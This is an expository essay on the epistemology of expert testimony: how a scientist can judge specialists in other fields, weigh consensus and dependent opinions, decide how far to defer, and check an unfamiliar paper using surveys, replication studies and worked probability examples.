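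Even a complete and correctly scored record can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once a round and interpreted the results with more or less error, and all of them could see how well the others had predicted the tosses so far. The community was less accurate when most scientists also moved towards the opinions of those with the best records than when they all used only their own tosses. The scientists whom others consulted most were also less likely to be the accurate ones.

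Huang explains that some scientists had good records early on through luck, and the others copied them. Soon everyone's opinions were so similar that further tosses could hardly separate the good judges from the bad. Having everyone ignore the records for the first 50 rounds helped most. Real research is much more complicated than tossing a coin, and Huang describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman that gave much more optimistic results. In that model, scientists learn slowly whom to consult. Still, an outsider should probably be cautious about a specialist whose reputation rests on a few early successes, especially if the rest of the field then followed that specialist.

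### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes criteria meant for anyone with a high school education and web access. She asks whether the people making a claim are in a position to know, whether they are honest, and whether they respond to objections from others who know the subject.

To judge whether someone is in a position to know, she ranks people in eight levels:

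1. laypeople
2. people with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. scientists from another field with relevant skills, such as a statistician judging the field's statistics
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish in the field
7. scientists whose findings other specialists build on
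8. leaders of the field

The weight their word deserves rises especially steeply over the last three levels. Scientists may find this ranking humbling, because a chemist with a Nobel Prize who talks about the climate is on level 3, below someone who has just finished a doctorate in climate science.

Anderson's warning signs of dishonesty include funding from someone with a stake in the claim, past misconduct, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Her signs that someone is evading criticism include avoiding peer review, refusing to share data without a good reason, and repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it. She imagines a man who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually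 disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no such fossils, and even someone who knows no palaeontology can see that he has not replied to the evidence.

If he had said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but Anderson accepts that his claim would have had the form of a reply. So the test can identify people who ignore their critics, but not those who answer them with falsehoods. A scientist can do a bit better than Anderson's layperson here, because she can look up whether the animals were reptiles.

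Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the great majority of a field's trustworthy specialists agree, and then to accept their view even if a handful dissent. On this advice, the biologist should find out what other physicists think instead of choosing between her two. If physicists have no settled view, she can publish her result under each correction.

### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that Goldman and Anderson have identified the right criteria for judging experts, and that people use them. But he thinks novices lack the expertise to use them well. In a debate, he expects a well-prepared advocate for an industry to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. If novices ask other experts to appraise the two speakers, they must then decide which appraisers to trust. Credentials do not settle long-running disputes either, because both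 sides have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaigns that cast doubt on climate science.

Agreement looks more promising, and Levy accepts that a consensus is strong evidence. But clever dissenters often admit that they are outnumbered and blame groupthink. To answer them, an outsider would have to know how much specialists should rely on one another. Scientists routinely rely on their colleagues, usually for good reasons, and the right amount varies even within a discipline. Counting citations does not help much, because scientists don't cite people they consider cranks, and an unfair clique wouldn't cite its critics either.

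People also dispute specialists' track records. Climate sceptics, for example, claim that the temperature record has been manipulated. Honest researchers sometimes disagree about what happened too. Studies have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, yet there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Success can be misleading even in simple cases. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the mechanic is clearly able to fit them, but the car may not have needed them.

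Climate scientists also have interests, since they need grants and want prestige. Their defenders often say that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that overturning it would take years of work, money and the help of other laboratories, and that a novice could reasonably suspect that social and financial pressure prevents it. He doesn't think climate scientists are as compromised as their paid critics, but he argues that a novice who is seriously unsure could not establish this from the outside.

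Levy concludes that the criteria only let people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main universities and journals will trust the people they endorse. A climate sceptic does the same with the institutions he trusts, and may be just as careful. Checking credentials more conscientiously would not help him, because he would check them against the wrong institutions. Levy also thinks that choosing between experts in a lasting dispute amounts to judging the dispute, so his "no trespassing" sign applies to outside scientists as well as to laypeople. He would rather change people's surroundings than advise them, for example by bringing reliable news sources to more people.

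Trained scientists can judge specialists in other fields better than many novices can. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that philosophers since Goldman have tended to treat novices as all alike, when they differ in how well they can judge a message and its source. A biologist already trusts roughly the right institutions, so extending that trust to other fields usually serves her well. She knows how journals and grants work, and will not mistake normal reliance on colleagues for a conspiracy. She can often tell from the methods sections whether two groups used the same data.

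She also doesn't have to solve the problem from scratch. Levy grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because an outsider can build on what the experts agree on. The two physicists probably agree on which measurement would settle their dispute, and she can ask them what it is. Most of Levy's examples are public controversies in which at least one side has an interest in confusing people, which is rare in disagreements between laboratories.

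A scientist who can follow a paper from another field easily overrates how well she can judge its author. She also can't learn from a methods section that the whole field picked up the same bad habit from the same textbook. She can't confirm that specialists' opinions are independent, but she can sometimes find clear evidence that they aren't, which is enough to stop her from counting one piece of evidence several times.

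### Do more specialists make a claim more likely?

Goldman warns about relying on how many people agree, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but an outsider who has heard him learns nothing more from hearing them.

He shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose that a specialist X believes a claim, and the outsider has already taken this into account. Then she learns that Y believes it too. She should multiply her odds by:

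> the probability that Y believes it, if X believes it and it is true, divided by the probability that Y believes it, if X believes it and it is false

If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. That could be because Y did a separate experiment, or looked for faults in X's reasoning and would probably have noticed a serious one.

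As an invented example, suppose the biologist initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the correction is too small. Each physicist she consults is right 70% of the time, so one physicist's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3.

| What the physicists say | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the correction is too small |
|---|---|---|
| One says it is too small | 2.3 | 70% |
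| Three say so, each from separate measurements | 12.7 | 93% |
| Three say so, all from one dataset | 2.3 | 70% |
| Two say so from separate measurements, and five who share another dataset disagree | 2.3 | 70% |

In the third row, the three physicists rely on the same dataset, so they are right or wrong together and count as one. In the last row, the five who disagree also count as one, so the two outweigh them. Most real cases fall between complete dependence and independence. Suppose a physicist reanalyses a colleague's data, and would agree 95% of the time if the colleague were right and 60% of the time if the colleague were wrong. Agreement from the reanalysis then has a ratio of about 1.6, so the two physicists together bring the biologist to about 79%. Two separate measurements would bring her to about 84%.

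Goldman accepts that when two experts disagree and all or nearly all the others side with one of them, an outsider may be justified in going by numbers. He objects to doing so when the split is more even, because members of the smaller group may be more reliable or less dependent on one another. He also denies that outsiders can assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise, since people who work on the same subject have very often been influenced by the same third person.

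The philosopher David Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but in *When experts disagree* (2007) he denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general. He says that the formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples of the guru and the rumours are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

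Coady's view deserves some sympathy because outsiders seldom know how reliable X is, and X's followers may be evidence about that. If ten capable physicists have adopted one group's correction without rederiving it, this suggests that the group does good work. In a later passage that Huang quotes, Coady says that experts who work closely together can usually recognise one another's expertise. Goldman could answer that physicists who choose their leader this carefully are not blind followers, because they would be less likely to follow somebody who was often wrong, and that his formula already accounts for this. So the mathematics does not seem to be the main problem. Outsiders need to know how carefully specialists usually choose whom to follow, and they cannot learn that from the formula.

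Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which can start when people decide one after another and can see what the earlier ones decided. Once the first few agree, the next person can reasonably go along with them even if her own evidence points the other way. Everyone after her then learns nothing from her choice, so a long line of people may be relying on the evidence of the first two or three. This gives the biologist a reason to ask her physicists separately, without telling them what the others said, and to ask each what their opinion is based on.

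### Finding out what a field believes

On large questions, someone has often already gathered the views of specialists. Anderson recommends reports by a field's leading bodies, reviews of the published research, and surveys of specialists. The best-known reports are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assess published climate research. In its 2007 report, the panel put the chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more. Such reports are useful to outsiders because specialists have already weighed the evidence and stated how confident they are. But they exist for only a few questions, and they go out of date.

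In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by rules they set in advance and summarise everything that fits. A review can also count how many papers take each position. Anderson describes a 2004 survey of papers on climate change in which 75% accepted or assumed that humans were changing the climate, 25% dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position, and none rejected the idea. But studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and Levy warns that reviews which pool published results often overstate the size of an effect for this reason.

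Published papers may never address the exact statement an outsider cares about, and they record what scientists thought over several years. The alternative is to ask the scientists. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Nearly all the emails came from a colleague at the scientist's own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. The survey received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 34%, compared with 25% for a leading survey on climate change and 7% for one on research integrity.

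Overall, 93.2% agreed that science has put it beyond doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. That seems low for something so well established, but some of the disagreement came from the wording. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the researchers asked scientists there again, using a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of the 143 who replied agreed and one was neutral. Other scientists may have objected to calling anything in science beyond doubt, and one explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it. Vickers and his colleagues therefore suggest using 93% as a rough benchmark for solid consensus in later surveys that use their method.

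Agreement in the survey stood at 95.2% halfway through and then fell, so people who replied late were less likely to agree, and those who never replied might have been less likely still. The physicists agreed as often as everyone else, at 93.5%, although few of them can have studied the virus, so they were presumably passing on what they had heard from virologists. The survey of 6,807 scientists therefore shows what scientists believe, but it doesn't supply 6,807 independent opinions.

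The right group to survey depends on the question. A narrow group of specialists knows more, but it may be tiny, and its members may all have learned from one another. A broad sample includes many people who are guessing or deferring. Vickers and his colleagues think that the more hybridized a question is, in Ballantyne's sense, the stronger the case for asking widely. It also helps to survey scientists in several countries. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it.

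### How a few voices can misrepresent a field

Without a survey, most outsiders learn what a field thinks from the few specialists whom journalists quote, so, Vickers (2026) argues in *Could it be aliens?*, they usually don't know what most scientists think about a discovery in the news. In April 2025, researchers reported that the planet K2-18b may have traces of gases that are associated with life on Earth. That September, NASA announced that a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls had markings of a kind that microbes often make on Earth. Newspapers quoted both excited and sceptical experts.

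A journalist who always looks for one supporter and one critic will find both whether the field is split evenly or 95 to 5. The likelihood ratio of such an article is close to 1, so readers learn almost nothing from it about how opinion divides. For *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists (scientists who study the possibility of life beyond Earth) soon after each announcement of a possible detection and asked whether scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life. The table shows the answers.

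| Answer | K2-18b (496 replies) | Mars rock (424 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Few astrobiologists thought that anyone had found life in either case, but they took the Martian evidence much more seriously. The biggest change was the fall in strong disagreement, so a reader who saw only the percentage who agreed would miss most of the difference. General pessimism about aliens doesn't explain the caution, because most astrobiologists think that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked them about this in 2024 (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, 2025), and 86.6% of the 521 who replied agreed (Durham University, *Do aliens exist?*).

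Neutral answers are harder to interpret. Someone who ticks "neutral" may think the odds are about even, or may simply prefer not to speculate. Vickers and colleagues counted each neutral answer as 50% when they converted the 2025 answers into average probabilities, and got 28% for K2-18b and 41% for Mars. About half of each figure comes from the neutral answers. Leaving them out gives roughly 20% and 35%, so the Mars rock still has the higher figure, but neither number precisely measures astrobiologists' confidence.

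Dissenters can also make a field look divided by collecting signatures. The Discovery Institute, which campaigns against the theory of evolution, has a list of more than 1,000 scientists who doubt it. Vickers and colleagues point out that the list includes mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. If all such people count as scientists, the world has at least 10 million of them, so 1,000 signatures are compatible with 99.99% accepting evolution. The true figure could also be lower. A list of names can't show what share of a field dissents, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign, were never asked or never heard of it.

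When the biologist sees a list of dissenters, she should find out how many of them work on the question and how many specialists work on it in total. If 500 of 2,000 specialists disagree with the majority, the field is divided, and an outsider should treat it that way.

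## How far to defer to specialists

Suppose the biologist finds that nearly all the physicists who measure tiny samples accept the standard background correction. She has read their papers, and one step still looks wrong to her. She has to decide how much her own reading should count against their opinion.

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that in nearly all cases people should give almost no weight to the view they find most persuasive, and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. Philosophers have developed stricter and looser versions of this advice, and they disagree most about whether an outsider's own reasons should count at all.

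### Replacing your own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons. Once the biologist recognises the physicists as authorities on accelerators, she should believe what they believe because they believe it, rather than add their opinion to her own evidence. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, on this view, the biologist doesn't forget her own reasons but may no longer use them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

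Zagzebski's main argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you know that an authority is right more often than you are on some range of questions. You could make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer extra weight when you disagree. You would then make mistakes only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes your answer, but at your own higher rate when you keep it. So you do best by following the authority every time.

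In an invented example, a physicist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about accelerators correctly, a biologist answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 42. The physicist will be right on 36 of those and the biologist on 6. If the biologist always follows the physicist, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80.

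Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predict the next flash of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on only 75% of the trials, which makes them right about 62% of the time. She concludes that someone who has found an expert should always follow the expert's advice.

In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes a more practical defence of deferring completely to specialists. A perfect reasoner could perhaps give the specialists' opinion a lot of weight and her own a little. But real people overrate their own judgment, so someone who means to give it a little weight will probably give it too much. Giving it none may be the best that people can manage.

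### The expert as adviser

Lackey thinks an expert's word is always evidence to weigh with the rest, even if it usually counts the most. She takes the expert witness as her model. Jurors often hear experts from both sides, and nobody tells them that one expert's testimony settles the matter.

Lackey argues that letting an authority's word replace what you already know leaves you defenceless when the authority says something absurd. In her example, a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything she already knows about women, she ought to believe him. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make you stop regarding someone as an authority, as it would if your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that you can recognise a claim as outrageous only by weighing it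 against everything else you know, which means that knowledge has not been replaced.

She also has two replies to the track-record argument. One is that people would match the rats without setting any reasons aside if they gave the expert's word so much weight that it always won. The other is that some policies do better than always following the expert, such as following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. In the invented example, a biologist who could pick out the 6 disagreements in which she was right would get 96 answers right instead of 90.

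This shows that replacement isn't the best policy for everybody, but it doesn't show that a particular outsider can do better. Each time the biologist overrides the physicist, she gains or loses one correct answer, so overriding helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it. She was right in 6 of 42 disagreements, or one in seven. To pass one half, she would need to be good at telling which of her objections are strong, and Ballantyne's argument about trespassing suggests that outsiders rarely are.

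Lackey's view also affects whom the outsider should ask. She imagines Matilda, an oncologist who comes back from a day off and has time only to hear from a competent colleague that a patient's scans show pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells the patient, and what she says is true and well founded. Lackey still thinks Matilda was not in a position to state it flatly, because she could not have answered any questions about the scans. If an expert's word replaced the patient's reasons, "because I said so" would be a good answer to such questions. Many people who speak for a consensus are in Matilda's position. A physicist who uses the standard correction every week may never have looked into where it came from.

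### A narrower kind of replacement

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of replacement on different grounds. They rely on undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. How the widgets look is then no longer evidence of their color, so looking again won't help.

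Constantin and Grundmann think that learning a specialist's opinion gives a layperson reason to believe that someone better at the job has already evaluated her evidence. If she uses that evidence again, she may count it twice. Say a physicist is 80% sure of a claim, partly because of a paper whose results are four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A biologist reads the same paper, multiplies the physicist's odds of 4 to 1 by 4 again, and becomes 94% sure, which makes her more confident than the physicist even though she knows nothing that he doesn't.

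Grundmann sets three conditions for this kind of replacement. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds evidence the specialist has not considered, that his opinion rests on anything outside his field, or that equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Grundmann thinks laypeople usually meet all three.

Grundmann also thinks the specialist's word replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the specialist's field. She can still reject a doctor's assurance that she isn't in pain, because she knows about her pain in a way the doctor cannot. She can also take into account that most other specialists disagree. But she should give no weight to the mere fact that a claim seems absurd to her. Grundmann imagines a student in an introductory logic course who finds an argument clearly invalid. His instructor, in a hurry, says it is valid and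 leaves. Grundmann thinks the student should believe the instructor.

Worsnip also notes that Lackey's absurd cases mostly involve one authority, and that it is hard to imagine the great majority of real specialists agreeing on something absurd. Scientific truths can be very counterintuitive, so an outsider who finds a consensus absurd may still have to accept it. For cases where specialists disagree, Worsnip cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that if they have failed to settle a question, an outsider should be even more doubtful that she can.

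Laypeople usually meet Grundmann's condition that they have no evidence the specialists haven't considered, but scientists will often fail it. The biologist knows that her extraction chemicals contain carbon, and the physicists may not. Both Lackey and Grundmann would let her use that knowledge. They would disagree about the step in the physicists' papers that looks wrong to her, because the physicists have presumably considered it already. Grundmann would have her give her doubt no weight, while Lackey would let her give it a little.

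In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks the same question about AI systems that are more reliable than human specialists, and sides with those who weigh all the evidence. Lange argues that users should defer to such a system unless nobody has validated it on that kind of question, it shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the users have reasons it probably didn't consider. Lange means this rule as an alternative to replacement, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's version of replacement, with a longer list of exceptions.

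### Can uncritical deference be rational?

These arguments mostly assume that people have found the right authorities. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) discuss people who have not. They criticise Neil Levy's *Bad Beliefs*, which they read as treating a climate sceptic who trusts a favourite podcaster as rational. Levy draws on evidence that humans copy apparently pointless actions more readily than other primates do. Such copying lets people inherit practices that nobody could have invented alone, even before they understand why the practices work. On this reading, fairly unquestioning deference is rational because it is how our species came to know so much.

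Simpson and Handfield reply that deference has these benefits only if people choose well whom to defer to. One of Levy's own examples is the 19th-century colonial explorers who dismissed indigenous people's advice about food, which could have saved their lives. The explorers constantly relied on other people, for navigation and other things, but only on members of their own group. Simpson and Handfield also imagine a member of a doomsday cult whose clever, charismatic leader has predicted the date the world will end. The date passes, and the leader explains that the world will end in twelve months instead. An outsider says it won't. Advice to trust authorities doesn't help the follower choose between the two, but the follower can see that the leader is making excuses.

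They add that a community needs a mix of people. If everyone defers, nobody notices when the accepted view is wrong, and if everyone investigates everything, the community ends up with a jumble of private opinions. The value of another sceptic depends on how many the community already has.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, answered that he had never defended uncritical deference, although he accepted some blame for presenting his view confusingly. He thinks people constantly filter what they hear by who says it and how plausible it is. For instance, the order of names on a ballot sways only voters who have no other basis for choosing. People may hold false beliefs about the climate because they are mistaken about who is reliable, even if they process testimony perfectly well.

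Levy agrees that the cult's followers should be critical, but he rejects a general rule of discounting anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics believe scientists did this by switching from "global warming" to "climate change" after some cold winters. He concludes that outsiders should be very slow to decide that specialists are wrong, and should never do so without help from others with expertise. Scientists should dissent in the narrow area they know well and defer nearly everywhere else.

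The two sides now agree that communities need both deference and dissent, and they differ mainly over what an outsider may conclude on her own. Levy's rule seems too strict for judging the cult, because anyone can see that the world has not ended, just as anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether Goldman's eclipse happens. The rule suits the biologist much better, because she cannot check the background correction by simple observation, and her sense that a step looks wrong is the kind of impression that has misled climate sceptics.

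### Deference as a probability

The idea of replacement has a mathematical form. Someone treats a specialist as an expert on a claim A if, for every number x:

> P(A | the specialist's probability for A is x) = x

P is the listener's own probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If a weather forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, a listener who treats the forecaster as an expert gives it 70% too, however likely the listener thought rain was before.

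Scientists shouldn't adopt a specialist's confidence in a claim when they know something relevant that the specialist doesn't. Suppose a physicist carbon-dates a biologist's DNA sample and is 90% sure that the ratio he measured reflects the DNA's true age. He doesn't know that her extraction chemicals contain carbon, and would be only 60% sure if he did. She shouldn't adopt his 90%, however good a physicist he is.

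The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), separated two reasons for deferring that the rule runs together. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information than you. An analyst expert deserves it because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports. You can copy a database expert's probability if her information includes all of yours. With an analyst expert, you need the probability she would give A if she also had your evidence, E:

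> P(A | the specialist's probability for A, given E, is x) = x

The technician who ran the accelerator that day is mostly a database expert, since he knows whether the machine was misbehaving. A statistician who has seen the biologist's complete data table is an analyst expert. The physicist is some of each, but he doesn't know about the chemicals, so the biologist should adopt the probability he would give if he did. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru. She will seldom be able to work out what the physicist would say, so she should tell him about the chemicals and ask.

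A different problem arises with specialists who doubt themselves. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts with the rule of adopting all the opinions of whoever is in fact the best judge. Suppose this is a physicist who is only 70% sure that she is the best judge. Once you assume that she is, you should be certain of it, but under the rule you should also be only 70% sure, and you can't be both. So the rule lets you defer only to experts who have no doubts about their own standing, and many of the best specialists have some.

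Other philosophers had proposed adopting the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this rule allows you to "defer" to someone you know to be wrong. In one of their examples, the expert gives only a 20% chance to whichever of two possibilities is true, so anyone who says 50-50 will do better. Yet the rule is satisfied, because in this artificial case learning that she was the expert would reveal the answer to her.

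"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to someone when you would rather make any decision using her opinions than your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. On this view, you can defer to an expert without copying her number, as long as you are willing to let her decide. You can also defer only on certain questions. For example, you might let a weather forecaster decide whether to cancel a picnic but not whether to throw out your old bananas.

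The post *Local Trust* applies this idea to an overconfident forecaster. In a similar, invented case, a forecaster gives rain a 20% chance on 50 of 100 days, and it rains on 10 of them. She says 75% on 25 days, and it rains on 17. She says 100% on the other 25, and it rains on all of them. When she says 75%, the right figure is 68%, so you shouldn't adopt her figure. But suppose you can buy a ticket each day for 72 cents that pays a dollar if it rains. If you know only that it rains on about half of all days, you will never buy one. She will buy one on each of the 50 days when she says 75% or 100%, spending $36 and collecting $42. You would do well to let her decide when to buy, even though her 75% forecasts are too high.

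### Are specialists really more reliable?

All these arguments depend on specialists being right more often than outsiders, which researchers can test directly when specialists make forecasts. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 experts in Britain, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the British public (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Each person predicted four measures of how large the pandemic would be by the end of that year, and for each gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

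The experts predicted more accurately than the public, and 44% of their ranges contained the true figure, compared with 12% of the public's. Numerical skill explained little of the difference, because the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test reached only 16%. But the experts were badly overconfident, since 75% of their ranges should have contained the true figure, and they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be.

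An outsider who shared the experts' 75% confidence would therefore have been far too sure, but she would still have done better to rely on the experts than on herself or her neighbours. There were only four true answers, all about the same pandemic, so one surprise could make most of the ranges wrong at once. The survey is stronger evidence that the experts knew more than the public, and weaker evidence of how overconfident epidemiologists usually are.

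The results are different for political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked them how likely it was that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than giving each of the three outcomes the same probability. They were also less accurate than simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue.

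Tetlock also asked experts to forecast events in regions outside their speciality, and they did about as well as the specialists. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than either group. So some knowledge of politics helped, but years of studying one country added very little.

When a specialist's advantage is this small, there is little reason to replace your own judgment with theirs. If the physicist in the earlier example were right 60% of the time and the biologist 58%, he would be right in only 52% of their disagreements. Deferring to him would hardly improve her accuracy, and a single good reason of her own could justify keeping her view.

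Tetlock tested forecasts of political events. He did not test knowledge of how parliaments or parties work, where specialists presumably do much better. Even so, his results suggest asking how specialists in a field learn that they are wrong. Staff at an accelerator laboratory regularly measure samples of known age and can see their errors within days, whereas a political forecaster may wait ten years for an outcome and then argue about what the forecast meant.

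### What an objection is worth

The biologist can now put illustrative numbers on her doubt about the background correction. Suppose the physicists' agreement gives the correction a 0.90 probability of being sound, or odds of 9 to 1. She then finds an objection that seems good to her. Outsiders often find plausible objections to sound methods, so she estimates that she is only twice as likely to find one if the consensus is wrong as if it is right. The odds fall to 9 to 2, and the probability to 0.82.

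She then takes the objection to a physicist who knows where the correction came from. He thinks about it and has no answer. Specialists can usually answer an outsider's objection to a sound method, so she estimates that his having no answer is ten times more likely if the consensus is wrong. That raises the odds that the consensus is wrong to 9 to 20, a probability of 0.31.

The physicist could also have had a good answer. Suppose the figure of ten comes from his being stumped 50% of the time if the consensus is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. He would then have a good answer 50% of the time if it is wrong and 95% of the time if it is right, so a good answer would have multiplied the odds that the consensus is wrong by about 0.53.

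| What the biologist has learned | How many times likelier if the consensus is wrong | Probability that the consensus is right |
|---|---|---|
| The physicists agree | | 0.90 |
| She has found an objection | 2 | 0.82 |
| The physicist has no answer to it | 10 | 0.31 |
| Or: the physicist has a good answer to it | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The biologist could learn much more by putting her objection to a specialist than she had by finding it. Finding it lowered her confidence in the consensus by only 8 percentage points, so she still had good reason to believe the consensus. To get below 0.5 without asking anyone, she would have needed four independent objections of the same quality, and they are unlikely to be independent if they all come from one misunderstanding. One conversation could lower her confidence to 0.31 or return it to where it started. On these numbers, she should expect the specialist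 to have a good answer about 87% of the time, so she has no reason to announce a discovery before she asks.

The example also shows why her doubt should count for something. The drop from 0.90 to 0.82 is too small to change her belief, but it is a good reason to write an email, which she would never have done if she had set her own reading aside completely.

The ratio of ten depends on whom she asks and how. If the physicist doesn't reply, she learns almost nothing, because busy people ignore emails about good and bad objections alike. She also learns little if he is stumped but, like Matilda, is only repeating what a colleague told him. She should send him the evidence behind the objection, such as which chemicals she used and how much carbon they contain, because he may never have seen it. If she can't tell whether his answer is good, she can ask another physicist about it without saying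 who gave it.

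## Checking a paper from a field you were not trained in

Suppose a colleague sends the biologist, who also teaches first-year students, a psychology paper reporting that a ten-minute walk before a memory test improves people's scores. (The paper is invented.) She wonders whether to send her students for a walk before exams. She knows no psychologists, but she can learn a good deal in an hour with the paper and a search engine. She should make these checks in order, because the early ones are quick and may answer her question.

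1. Work out exactly what the researchers claim, and for which people and conditions. Their claim may turn out not to bear on her question.
2. Look for a review. If specialists have already weighed the evidence, she can read their verdict instead.
3. Look at the strength of the evidence and the size of the sample, which show how easily chance could have produced the result.
4. See whether the researchers shared their data and code. If they did, other people could have caught mistakes in the analysis.
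5. Search for replications, which show whether the result holds up in new data.
6. Read what specialists have written in reply. They may have found a fault that would never have occurred to her.

### The claim and the reviews

A title usually gives the broadest version of a claim, while the methods section shows what the researchers tested. In the invented paper, 60 undergraduates at one university walked or sat still for ten minutes and then tried to recall a list of words, but none of them took an exam. Outsiders can easily apply a finding to people and conditions that the study didn't cover, so the biologist should write the claim down in one sentence that names the people, the comparison and the measurement.

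She may still not know which of the conditions matter. Researchers in SCORE, a large-scale programme that tested claims from social and behavioural science, often ran into this problem. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to prompt people's political reactions. Researchers repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what about Obama produced the effect, which takes a specialist to judge.

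If a review exists, the biologist should check whether the reviewers corrected for the bias Levy warned about, which arises because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of all the results in 200 of the programme's papers were statistically significant, meaning they passed the usual test for ruling out chance. Researchers rarely guess right that often, so many of their failures were probably never published. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each original result in SCORE with its replication, using methods that included corrections for this bias. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original.

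### Strength of evidence and sample size

Most papers in these fields report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. Journals usually want a value below 0.05. A value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, and an outsider can spot one without knowing any psychology.

The results table in Marcoci and colleagues (2025), *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, shows how much a claim's original p-value can reveal about whether it will replicate. Researchers repeated 29 studies from early in the pandemic with samples large enough to give a clear answer, and the original p-value is available for 27 of them. Of the 19 claims with a p-value below 0.001, 14 replicated, compared with only 3 of the 8 with a weaker value. A reader who predicted that the first group would replicate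 and the second would not would have been right about 19 of the 27 claims, or 70%. The numbers are small, and a rule like this tends to look better on the data that suggested it.

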